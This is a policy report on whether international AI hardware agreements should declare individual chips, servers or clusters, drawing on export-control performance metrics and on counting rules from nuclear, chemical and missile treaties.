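# Choosing the unit of declaration for AI computing hardware: chips, servers or clusters above a threshold

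## What can be declared: chips, servers and clusters

AI computing hardware is the specialised processors on which companies and governments train and run AI models, and the machines and networks that connect them. Researchers have proposed several international agreements to limit or monitor AI development, most of which focus on hardware because training the largest models takes thousands of expensive chips and only a few companies can make them. Under such an agreement, each state would first declare the hardware it holds, giving the other parties a list that inspectors could check.

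The drafters then have to choose the unit of declaration, which is whether each entry in the list stands for a single chip, a server containing several chips, or a cluster of many servers. A company with 8,000 H100s (a widely used NVIDIA chip introduced in 2022) in 1,000 servers on one network could have 8,000 entries in its declaration, or 1,000, or one. The choice would affect what an inspector compares and how the company could leave something out. No treaty of this kind is in force, so claims about how a unit would perform rest on argument, estimates and some experience with export controls.

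### From the chip to the data centre

The smallest unit is the accelerator, or AI chip, a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Many accelerators are GPUs, a type of chip first developed for graphics. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU.

An accelerator does no useful work by itself. Manufacturers mount several, commonly eight, in a server, which is one chassis with ordinary processors, memory, power supplies and network ports. Some customers buy from chip designers such as NVIDIA, and others buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, or through distributors and resellers. As a result, many owners never handle a loose chip. NVIDIA also sells rack-scale systems such as the GB200 NVL72, which puts 72 accelerators in one cabinet and joins them with the kind of fast link that normally runs inside a single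 server, so the word "server" has become less exact.

A cluster is a set of servers networked to work on one computing job. A data centre is the building or campus that supplies the space, power and cooling. One building may hold several clusters with different owners, and a colocation operator rents space and power to customers who own their machines. The Malaysian analyst Royce Tan points out in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that such operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing capacity. One job can also draw on machines at several sites if the connection between them is good enough.

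The networks differ greatly in speed, which matters because developers split a large model across many chips that must keep exchanging partial results. Inside an H100 server, each chip can send about 450 gigabytes a second to the other chips. Its connection to other servers is typically a port of about 50 gigabytes a second. Links between data centres are even slower per chip, and they add delay with distance.

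Large training runs need many chips working together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would prohibit any training run of more than 10^24 operations. A single H100 at its theoretical top speed would need about 32 years to perform that many. A thousand of them would need about 12 days, provided that the network kept them all busy. Real training runs would take longer because they reach only part of the theoretical speed.

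### Measuring an accelerator

Computing speed is the number of arithmetic operations a chip can perform in a second. The H100 can perform about 989 trillion, but only on numbers in a particular format.

Computers can store numbers at different levels of precision. FP16, also called half precision, uses 16 bits (binary digits) per number, and FP8 uses 8. FP8 is less precise, but it halves the memory each number takes and lets the H100 do twice as many operations per second, about 1,978 trillion. Developers use both formats. Scher and colleagues, for instance, assume FP8 when they estimate the cost of training runs. A treaty that limited operations per second without naming the format would therefore be ambiguous by a factor of two.

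The US government met this problem in its export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries. The relevant entry in the control list is 3A090, which the Commerce Department rewrote in October 2023 through Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The measure that goes with the entry is Total Processing Performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

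MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers' data sheets count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The product 2 × MacTOPS therefore normally equals the speed on the data sheet. For the H100, the result is 989 × 16 = 15,824 in FP16 and 1,978 × 8 = 15,824 in FP8. Because the formula multiplies speed by bit length, a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting the speed in a more convenient format.

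TPP uses a chip's ordinary, dense speed. NVIDIA also advertises a "sparse" speed, which is twice as high because it assumes that the chip can skip many of the zeros in a calculation. A drafter who used the sparse speed by mistake would double the TPP of every H100.

TPP adds up across chips. Exporters applying for a licence must state each item's total TPP, summed over its chips, according to the US regulations as they appeared in August 2026 on CustomsMobile, a website that reposts them. A server with eight H100s therefore has a TPP of 126,592, and the company with 1,000 such servers holds about 126.6 million.

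Most treaty proposals and many researchers prefer a simpler unit, the H100-equivalent. It is the computing speed of one H100, so a chip with twice the speed counts as two. When speed is measured by TPP, a chip's H100-equivalents are its TPP divided by 15,824. The threshold in a US rule of November 2026, 12 million TPP, equals about 758 H100-equivalents, or just under 95 servers of eight H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the figure as about 750, citing the technology news site TechCrunch.

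A chip's usefulness depends on its memory as well as its speed. An accelerator keeps the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, in fast memory beside the processor. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes in FP16, which is too much for one H100, but only 70 gigabytes in FP8, which fits. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read that memory, is about 3.35 terabytes a second on the H100. The chip must read nearly all the parameters to write each fragment of a word, so in the simplest arrangement it could generate at most about 48 fragments a second for one user from the 70-gigabyte model, however fast its arithmetic.

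Two chips with the same TPP can therefore differ considerably in practice. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory, so it counts as one H100-equivalent by speed and nearly 1.8 by memory. This matters for any agreement that includes China, since the H200 was the most advanced NVIDIA chip that Chinese buyers could obtain under licence in November 2026, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

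### What a declaration is for

Inspectors check a declaration for correctness, meaning that its entries are true, and for completeness, meaning that it leaves nothing out. Both terms come from nuclear safeguards.

An inspector can check whether a declaration is correct by comparing it with the hardware on site. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an inspector of exported chips would compare the number of chips and their serial numbers with the reported ones, and physically read the serial numbers of a random sample. The inspector would need a record of what should be there. The US government's existing records are a poor substitute, because licence applications and export filings show how much hardware suppliers have shipped to a customer over time, but little about what is in a given hall today. A declaration would have to give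 holdings at a stated date, and whoever submits it would have to update it.

Servers that match their declaration may also be fakes. Avellar and Grunewald recount the 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men illegally shipped servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas, bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, for inspectors to find. An inspector who only counted servers and read labels could have passed the site. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors also test whether the equipment runs and check the stickers for tampering.

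Completeness is harder to check, because the inspector has to find things that nobody has listed. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect most existing hardware to enter an agreement through declarations when states join, and reserve detection for whatever stays hidden. They illustrate the difficulty with figures from the research institute Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI looked for large facilities using public sources, and could place only 15% of the total in specific facilities. A government with intelligence services should do better, but a state could still omit tens of thousands of chips and remain well inside the present uncertainty.

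Declaring individual chips can help inspectors check that declarations are complete. If every chip has an entry from the day it leaves the factory, inspectors can notice when one is no longer declared. Koopmanschap and Barten think this kind of tracking is feasible for new chips, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and three firms make the fast memory. Chips that owners bought before the agreement have no such record. Methods that work on a whole cluster tend to help only with checking that declarations are correct. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the line between a data centre and the outside world that would record the traffic, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared use. The paper treats preventing undeclared computing as out of scope.

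### The three candidate units

With the chip as the unit, each entry is one accelerator with a serial number, an owner and usually a location. This is the most popular unit in published proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found a chip location registry in seven, including MIRI's. They do not list one for the eighth, the "Global Compute Pause Button" of Al Ramiah and colleagues, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) includes chip registries among its tools. A chip is a stable thing to list because it remains the same object when its owner moves it to another machine, but the list would run to millions of entries.

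If the server is the unit, each entry covers one chassis or one rack-scale system and lists the type and number of chips inside. Koopmanschap and Barten's categories for the eight proposals include no server registry, so the case for this unit comes mainly from trade practice. Builders sell servers as finished products, and US export law lists them under their own entry, 4A090, separate from the one for chips. Inspectors can also count servers without opening them, although the Super Micro case shows the limits of such counts.

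If the unit is the cluster, each entry is a networked set of hardware above some capacity. MIRI is the main proponent of this approach. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about two ordinary servers, outside monitored facilities. They would also track individual chips, so their scheme mixes units. A list of clusters is short and closely reflects the parties' concern about the ability to train a large model. However, it requires a rule for where one cluster ends and the next begins, and it omits hardware below the threshold.

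### The law and the talks in late 2026

No state has an international duty to declare its AI hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes international proposals in this field as conceptual or in early negotiation, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

The closest binding rules are national trade controls. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, sets out an export-control rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips or servers to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million TPP, which applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones that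 share work as a unified whole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). US law therefore already aggregates computing power by cluster, or by something close to it. But the total covers only the computing power that a data centre provides to these customers, and the agency does not ask anyone to list all the hardware they own.

The November rule also rescinds the Data Center Validated End-User programme, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That programme was closer to a declaration, since approved foreign data centres kept inventory logs and sent the US government a report twice a year, as Avellar and Grunewald describe. The remaining reporting arrangement is narrower. US-headquartered recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil are exempt from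 a new licence requirement on condition of regular reports. Katten says these reports are monthly, and Morrison Foerster says the exporter or other party making the transfer must submit them.

Malaysia may go further. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November that a planned law would require data centres to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of GPUs they import. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) adds the identity of the operators and their locations. The Straits Times reported that he later limited the requirement to GPUs under US export controls. The government expects to table its data centre bill in 2027. If Parliament passes something like it, operators would report a count of chips for each data centre. But a count of imports would stop matching the number of chips a data centre holds as operators retire or move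 machines.

The United States and China, the two states that matter most for any agreement, are holding talks on AI, but these have not publicly covered hardware declarations. Berkowitz reported in September that a new bilateral dialogue would meet by November (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent set out its agenda, which covers good practice in testing models before release, human control of the technology, and a direct channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced one further point of agreement, that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI.

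Other news from Shenzhen gives little reason to expect a quick move towards declarations. Xi asked for closer coordination on safety risks, but Chinese ministries objected to the new US chip rule, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The two presidents planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

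## How nuclear, chemical and missile treaties choose what to count

Negotiators of earlier arms control treaties also had to choose a unit, and they chose different ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, tracks uranium and plutonium by weight. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, states declare factories according to how much of certain chemicals each one produces in a year. New START, the most recent treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, listed individual missiles and bombers.

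Each treaty's unit depends on the violation its parties feared. A few kilograms of plutonium from any plant are enough for a bomb, so the IAEA has to account for plutonium by the kilogram. An army would need tonnes of nerve or mustard agent, which only a factory could make, so chemical inspectors look at what factories produce. A single missile can destroy a city, so the United States and Russia counted missiles.

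Whichever unit a treaty uses, a state could try to avoid declaring what it has by dividing it into parts too small to count. The treaties contain rules against this, but some of those rules have gaps.

### Nuclear material by weight

Most states have promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and they make agreements with the IAEA that let inspectors check. The model for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Its stated objective is to detect in good time any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material from peaceful uses. The text gives no figure, but in practice the IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as the approximate amount from which a state could make one bomb.

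Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. It makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, up to 5% of the fuel in most power reactors and around 90% of the uranium in a typical bomb. Enrichment is the process of raising this share.

Plant operators keep accounts for each "material balance area", a zone where they can measure everything that enters and leaves. Each entry is a batch, a quantity of material with a single set of measurements. The operator records its weight in grams for plutonium and enriched uranium and in kilograms for natural uranium and thorium. An area that starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 40 should then hold 310. If the operator measures the stock and finds 309.2, the other 0.8 kilograms is "material unaccounted for", and the IAEA reports that figure to the state with its margin of error. An operator who removed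 a few grams at a time would raise the figure over the year. However, a plant that handles tonnes of material has measurement errors large enough to hide some theft.

Some materials are much easier to make into a bomb than others, so INFCIRC/153 also has a weighted unit, the effective kilogram. For plutonium, it is the weight in kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. Ten kilograms of 90% enriched uranium therefore equal 8.1 effective kilograms (10 × 0.9 × 0.9), while ten kilograms of 5% reactor fuel equal only 0.025. Ten tonnes of natural uranium equal one effective kilogram.

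Any place that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material is a "facility", and the state must give the IAEA information about its design. Reactors, enrichment plants and similar installations are facilities however much they hold. Other places, such as a university laboratory with a small stock, are "locations outside facilities". The state supplies an address for each, a general description of how people use the material and an outline of the accounting procedures.

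A state that kept 900 grams of plutonium in each of ten laboratories would have 9 kilograms in total but no site that counted as a facility. It would still have to declare all of the plutonium, because the one-kilogram threshold affects only how much the state reports about each site. States can ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts, but the limit on exemptions applies to the whole country. It is one kilogram for plutonium and enriched uranium together (weighted by enrichment), ten tonnes for natural uranium and twenty tonnes for thorium. At least 8 of the 9 kilograms would therefore stay under safeguards. A state must also notify the IAEA of small shipments to or from the same country if they add up to more than one effective kilogram within three months.

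Dividing the plutonium could still reduce the number of inspections. A site with up to five effective kilograms receives at most one routine inspection a year. For a larger plant that processes plutonium, the annual limit on routine inspection is at least 450 inspector-days. A state with 40 kilograms in one such plant could therefore expect much closer attention than a state with 5 kilograms in each of eight plants. The IAEA can seek special inspections if it finds the state's information inadequate, but it must first consult the state.

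### Nuclear equipment

Material accounts are of little use if a state has a secret plant. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment programme alongside its declared activities. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), or INFCIRC/540, was partly a response. States that adopt it also report certain equipment, even when it contains no uranium.

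Annex II of the protocol lists the equipment whose export a state must report. For gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed, the annex lists complete rotors and also parts such as rotor tubes, baffles, end caps, bearings and housings. A rotor tube is reportable if it was specially designed for a centrifuge, has walls at most 12 millimetres thick and a diameter between 75 and 400 millimetres, and is made of one of a few very strong materials, such as maraging steel. Because the parts have their own entries, a state must still report centrifuges that its companies export in pieces.

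Every quarter, the state reports what it exported, how many of each item, where the buyer intends to use them and the date of each export. The IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm the details. One entry can cover a thousand identical rotor tubes, and the protocol does not require serial numbers. According to the annex, the quantity is evidence of the buyer's plans, because an enrichment plant needs thousands of centrifuges.

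The annex sets no minimum quantity for centrifuge parts, so a single rotor tube is reportable. It sets minimums for materials with many ordinary uses. For example, exports of nuclear-grade graphite become reportable above 30 tonnes to any one recipient country in any 12 months. Splitting an order into several small shipments to the same country within that period doesn't avoid reporting. But a buyer who brought in 25 tonnes through each of three countries could stay under the limit.

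States also declare certain kinds of domestic manufacturing. Annex I lists 15 activities, including making rotor tubes and assembling centrifuges. For each location, the state describes the "scale of operations" and updates the description every year. The protocol does not define scale or require a count of the items made. A state must declare a workshop that makes ten rotor tubes a year as well as a factory that makes ten thousand.

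A state could also put a programme's sensitive work at one address and its supporting work at another. The IAEA can ask about any location that it considers "functionally related" to a declared site, and the state must make every reasonable effort to explain what happens there. Inspectors can therefore follow a connection between two places even if different organisations run them, but only if they already suspect that the connection exists.

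The protocol combines two thresholds for uranium that is not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment. A state must report each location with more than ten tonnes. It must also add up the uranium at other locations with more than one tonne each, and report the total if it exceeds ten tonnes. Nine stores of nine tonnes would therefore appear as a national total of 81 tonnes, but a hundred stores of 900 kilograms, or 90 tonnes in all, would not appear.

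### Chemical production by the year

Chemical weapons are harder to separate from ordinary industry. Phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, is also a raw material for plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore sorts chemicals into three schedules, roughly by how relevant they are to warfare and how much industry uses them (UK government, 2016). Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets much lower thresholds for the more dangerous chemicals.

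| Chemicals | Example | State declares a site above (per year) | Inspectors can visit above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Almost any production | Any declared production facility |
| Schedule 2, part A, starred | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, rest of part A | Amiton, a nerve agent | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | Thiodiglycol, used to make mustard agent | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
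| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no civilian use, so the Chemical Weapons Convention also limits each state to a total of one tonne of them for all permitted purposes. States do not have to declare laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine. Another part of the convention's annex requires states to list sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year of organic chemicals outside the schedules. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which are common in chemical weapons.

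For Schedules 2 and 3, the declaration thresholds are lower than the inspection thresholds, so a site whose output is growing should already be on the list by the time inspectors have the right to visit it. The UK government (2025) notes that the declaration thresholds for Schedule 2 are a tenth of the inspection thresholds.

The thresholds apply to plant sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a plant site as one or more plants in the same locality under one operational control, together with shared services such as offices, laboratories and waste treatment. A plant is a fairly self-contained building or area containing one or more units, which are the sets of equipment that make a chemical.

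The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare sites that "comprise one or more plants which produced" more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, but it is not entirely clear whether the threshold applies to each plant or to all of them together. The UK government's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025) adds the plants' output together. In its example, three plants on one site expect to make 10, 5 and 6 tonnes, and the company has nothing to submit because the total is 21 tonnes. If each plant expected to make 15 tonnes, the total would be 45 and the company would have to declare the site.

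A company could instead divide its production between sites. Ten sites making 29 tonnes each would produce 290 tonnes with none reaching the threshold. On a literal reading, even two neighbouring plants could count as separate sites if different companies controlled them. The convention partly deals with this by requiring each state to report national totals for every Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical. But a government can include small producers only if it collects figures from them, and inspectors could not work out from the total which sites to visit.

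Avoiding declaration by dividing production between years is harder for Schedule 2 chemicals than for Schedule 3 chemicals. A state must declare a Schedule 2 site that exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years or is expected to exceed it in the next year. For Schedule 3, the look-back period is only one year.

Companies worry that declarations will reveal commercial secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore has states report each site's output of Schedule 3 chemicals in broad ranges, starting with 30 to 200 tonnes and 200 to 1,000 tonnes. Because the first range ends at the inspection threshold, inspectors can tell which sites they are entitled to visit without knowing the exact output.

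### Missiles, bombers and warheads

New START took effect in 2011. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* lists the treaty's three limits for each side: 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 800 launchers and heavy bombers whether deployed or not, and 1,550 deployed warheads.

The owner marked each missile and heavy bomber with a unique identifier made up of letters and numbers. The two sides exchanged lists of these identifiers and notified each other when a missile moved or left service. An inspector at a base could read the identifier on a missile and check whether it should be there. This made it harder to show inspectors the same missile at two bases, or to replace a listed missile with an unlisted one. The identifiers could not reveal a missile that the owner had never listed,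 so each side relied on satellites and other intelligence to find those.

The United States and Russia changed how they counted missile warheads between START I and New START. Under START I, each type of missile counted as carrying a fixed number, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Under New START, they counted the actual number of re-entry vehicles, the cones that each carry one warhead down through the atmosphere. This was more accurate, but inspectors had to examine the front of a missile to check the count.

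The negotiators chose a much rougher rule for bombers. The New START Treaty counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many more. The rule was easy to check. Neither country normally kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so inspectors would have found few to count there. Counting the weapons accurately would have required access to the bunkers where they were stored.

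Because each bomber counted as one warhead, the total no longer showed how many weapons each side could use. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) called this a "fake" counting rule and pointed out that it left room under the limit for more warheads on missiles. A country with 50 bombers and 16 weapons for each would have 800 bomber weapons but count them as 50. It could then put 1,500 warheads on missiles, for a real total of 2,300 under a limit of 1,550. Moving weapons from missiles to bombers would also have lowered a country's official count without reducing its arsenal.

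A country could also have kept its missiles out of their launchers and its warheads in storage. The limit of 800 partly addressed this because it included empty launchers, which restricted how many stored missiles a country could fire. The two sides also agreed to ban systems for rapidly reloading launchers, according to the Arms Control Association. But the treaty did not limit stored warheads, so either side could have put them back on its missiles if the treaty broke down.

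### What carries over to computing hardware

Counting servers could create the same problem as the bomber rule. If a treaty counted each server as one regardless of how many chips it held, a rack-scale system with 72 accelerators would count the same as an ordinary server with eight. Owners would have a reason to buy the larger machines, and the number of declared servers could fall while total computing power rose. Each server's entry would therefore need to state its number of chips or H100-equivalents.

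H100-equivalents resemble effective kilograms, since both convert different things into one measure of usefulness. The physics of uranium does not change, and the effective kilogram still has its 1972 definition, but chip designers release new chips every year with different balances of speed and memory. Under INFCIRC/540, the IAEA's board can amend the annexed lists of equipment and activities on expert advice, and the changes take effect four months later. Drafters could put the chip definitions in a similar annex, so that states would not have to renegotiate the treaty for each generation of chips.

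An agreement on AI hardware could also adopt the nuclear limit on exemptions, letting a state leave out small holdings only up to a national total. This would remove much of the incentive to split clusters, but the state would need to know about its small holdings, as states do with nuclear material.

The thresholds themselves are harder to transfer, because fewer chips can do the same work in more time. A state with a tenth of the plutonium it needs for a bomb gets no closer by waiting, but a hundred H100s at top speed could complete a training run at MIRI's proposed limit in about 117 days, compared with 12 for a thousand. A threshold for clusters therefore depends partly on how long the parties think a secret training run could go unnoticed.

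Clusters also change more easily than factories. Their owners can connect or separate servers by changing the network, and can move servers to another building within days, so a declaration of clusters could be out of date soon after a state submits it. Drafters could borrow the look-back rule for Schedule 2 chemicals and require states to declare any cluster that exceeded the threshold during the past few years. The IAEA's right to ask about functionally related locations could help with clusters that span several sites, but inspectors would need some sign that the sites were working together.

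Individual chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. They are separate objects, so the records for a hall with 8,000 chips should match a physical count exactly, with no allowance for measurement error. They also leave the factory with serial numbers, much like the identifiers on New START's missiles. But AI chips number in the millions and are small enough for a smuggler to carry, whereas each side in New START had only a few hundred deployed missiles and bombers, all large and most at known bases.

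## Declaring every accelerator

A declaration with one entry for each chip is a chip registry. Three papers from 2023 described such a registry in detail, each for a different reason. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit proposed that inspectors examine random samples of chips for traces of forbidden training runs, which would require a directory of chip owners to sample from. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker worked out how states could check a registry with methods from nuclear treaties, though he calls his scheme an illustration and not a policy suggestion. In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald wanted the US government to notice smuggling, which is hard to do without a record of where exported chips are supposed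 to be.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

A registry is easiest to start at the factory, because few plants can make advanced processors. Shavit put the number at fewer than two dozen in 2023. These plants print many copies of a design onto a silicon disc called a wafer. Workers there or at other companies then cut the wafer into individual pieces, called dies, and seal them in packages with fast memory. Shavit would make each company in this chain responsible for the pieces it receives, so the last holder of a missing wafer would have to account for it. Some dies always fail their tests, so a plant could hide good ones by reporting them as failures. Baker's remedies include instruments on the chip-making machines and permanent monitoring of shipments leaving the site.

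Starting declarations at the factory also covers chips that are never sold. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied a possible US registry before the 2024 election, found that NVIDIA and AMD had more than 95% of the market, so the government would need to work with only two or three companies. But it also found that most other designers keep their chips and rent out access to them. A registry based only on sales records would therefore miss many of Google's TPUs.

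Each chip then needs an identifier that stays with it for life. Shavit notes that serial numbers are often burned into the chip, where software can read them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting with reports of transfers from producers, sellers and resellers, then extending the system to individual chips by giving each one a digital or physical ID. Baker's entries would also include each chip's technical specifications and location, and states would declare chipmaking machines too.

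A chip may pass through a server builder and a distributor before anyone switches it on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would require a registry to record the chip's new owner and location at every sale, and rates such a registry as highly feasible in less than a year. If buyers and sellers both had to report, a chip removed from one company's list but not added to another's would show up as a mismatch. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes the Global Compute Pause Button, would also have inspectors compare the registry with factory output, customs papers and the purchase records of large cloud companies.

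Once someone installs the chip, its entry needs an address. If the owner rents space from a colocation operator, drafters would have to decide whether the owner or the operator reports it. Baker would also allow chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and scrapping sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. A chip found anywhere else would be a violation, whether or not anyone was using it.

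The allowance for transit gives operators an excuse for missing chips. If an inspector asked to see a chip that the operator had secretly moved, the operator could claim to have shipped it the day before. Baker suggests a minimum period for which a site must hold each chip before sending it on, so that inspectors always have a chance to see it.

Chips also break. CNAS roughly estimates that about 5% of A100s, NVIDIA's main data-centre chip before the H100, fail each year under heavy use. The A100's specifications imply less than 1%, but CNAS multiplied that by about five because an older NVIDIA chip in the Titan supercomputer lasted only about a fifth as long as its specifications implied. At 5%, a company with 8,000 chips would report 400 failures a year. If only 1% failed, the company could report 320 working chips as dead every year, enough to fill 40 servers, and its figures would look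 normal.

Shavit would have the authorities investigate when an owner loses a large number of chips, but an owner who slightly overstated losses each year might not trigger an investigation. Requiring owners to hand over broken chips or keep them for inspection would be safer. For scrapped chips, Baker would have inspectors or cameras watch their destruction at a designated site, so that an owner could not report them as melted down and then sell them. Owners could also store old chips until they were obsolete, but drafters would have to define "obsolete", and many owners would prefer to sell.

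### What counts as one chip

"Chip" can mean a die or a package. The H100 has one main processor die in each package, so counting dies gives the same number as counting packages. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, has two main processor dies in each package.

NVIDIA has changed how it counts GPUs. It named its Blackwell cabinet NVL72 after the 72 packages inside. In March 2025, it announced that it would count dies from then on, and named a planned Rubin cabinet NVL144, though that cabinet also had 72 packages. In January 2026, it presented the same cabinet as the Vera Rubin NVL72. Under a treaty that relied on the manufacturer's count of GPUs, the Blackwell cabinet would have had 72 entries and its successor 144, then 72 after the name changed.

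The package is a better unit to declare than the die. An owner cannot separate the dies in a package and use them independently, and a technician who repairs a server replaces the whole package along with the board it sits on. The die matters mainly at the factory, where inspectors would compare the number of dies that passed testing with the number of finished packages. Drafters would also need to require a count of physical packages, because software can divide one H100 into as many as seven virtual GPUs.

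A few processors are much larger than an ordinary chip package. The American company Cerebras makes the WSE-3 from most of a wafer, without cutting it into dies, and advertises a speed of 125 quadrillion operations a second. If that figure refers to ordinary half-precision arithmetic, one WSE-3 is as fast as about 126 H100s. A treaty could treat it as one chip, as long as the declaration includes its TPP.

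| Processor | TPP | Speed in H100-equivalents | Memory | Memory in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20, made for the Chinese market | 2,368 | 0.15 | 96 GB | 1.2 |
| A100, larger version | 4,992 | 0.32 | 80 GB | 1.0 |
| RTX 4090, a gaming card | 5,285 | 0.33 | 24 GB | 0.3 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 1.0 | 80 GB | 1.0 |
| B200, a Blackwell chip | 36,000 | 2.3 | 192 GB | 2.4 |
| WSE-3 | about 2 million | about 126 | 44 GB | 0.55 |

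A raw count of chips would therefore be misleading. If two states each had 100,000 accelerators, one with H20s and the other with B200s, the second would have 15 times the computing speed. A company that replaced 8,000 H100s with 4,000 B200s would halve its count while increasing its computing speed by about 14%. If every entry includes TPP, the total computing speed will be correct whether the parties count packages or dies. Entries should also include memory capacity, because the H20 is slower than the H100 but can hold a larger model.

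### Which chips to leave out

Few people want a treaty that makes gamers register their computers. Speed alone is a poor basis for exempting them, although a performance floor, below which no chip has to be declared, would be the simplest rule. As the table shows, the RTX 4090, a gaming card, is slightly faster than the A100, on which companies trained many large models. Any floor low enough to include the A100 would therefore include the RTX 4090 too.

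US export controls have had the same difficulty. The first version of the rules, in October 2022, also covered how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. NVIDIA responded by designing versions with slower links for China, and the US government dropped that test in October 2023. According to an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the 2023 rules used total performance, performance density and a chip's intended market. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres, about 19 for the H100. Including it prevents manufacturers from escaping the rules by splitting a fast chip into several slower ones. The rules treat chips for data centres more strictly than chips for consumers.

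Memory is another way to tell AI chips from gaming cards. If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, publishes a draft treaty whose notes say that inspectors could currently recognise AI chips by their specialised circuits for multiplying tables of numbers and their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor. Gaming cards normally use cheaper memory. But a memory test would miss the WSE-3, which has no high-bandwidth memory because it stores data on the wafer itself.

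A definition could combine the tests. For example, states might declare any processor with at least 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and any other processor that exceeds 4,800 TPP and that its manufacturer sells for data centres. This would include every processor in the table except the RTX 4090. The 32-gigabyte minimum would exclude a few old gaming cards that also used high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers would probably design products to fall just below these limits, so the parties would have to revise the limits regularly.

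### The case for counting individual chips

The main advantage of a chip registry is that it does not depend on how owners group their chips. A company with 8,000 H100s has 8,000 entries whether it keeps them in one hall, spreads them across ten cities or reconnects them every week. Moving an eight-chip server changes only the address in eight entries. Drafters do not need to define where a cluster ends, and owners gain nothing by dividing one.

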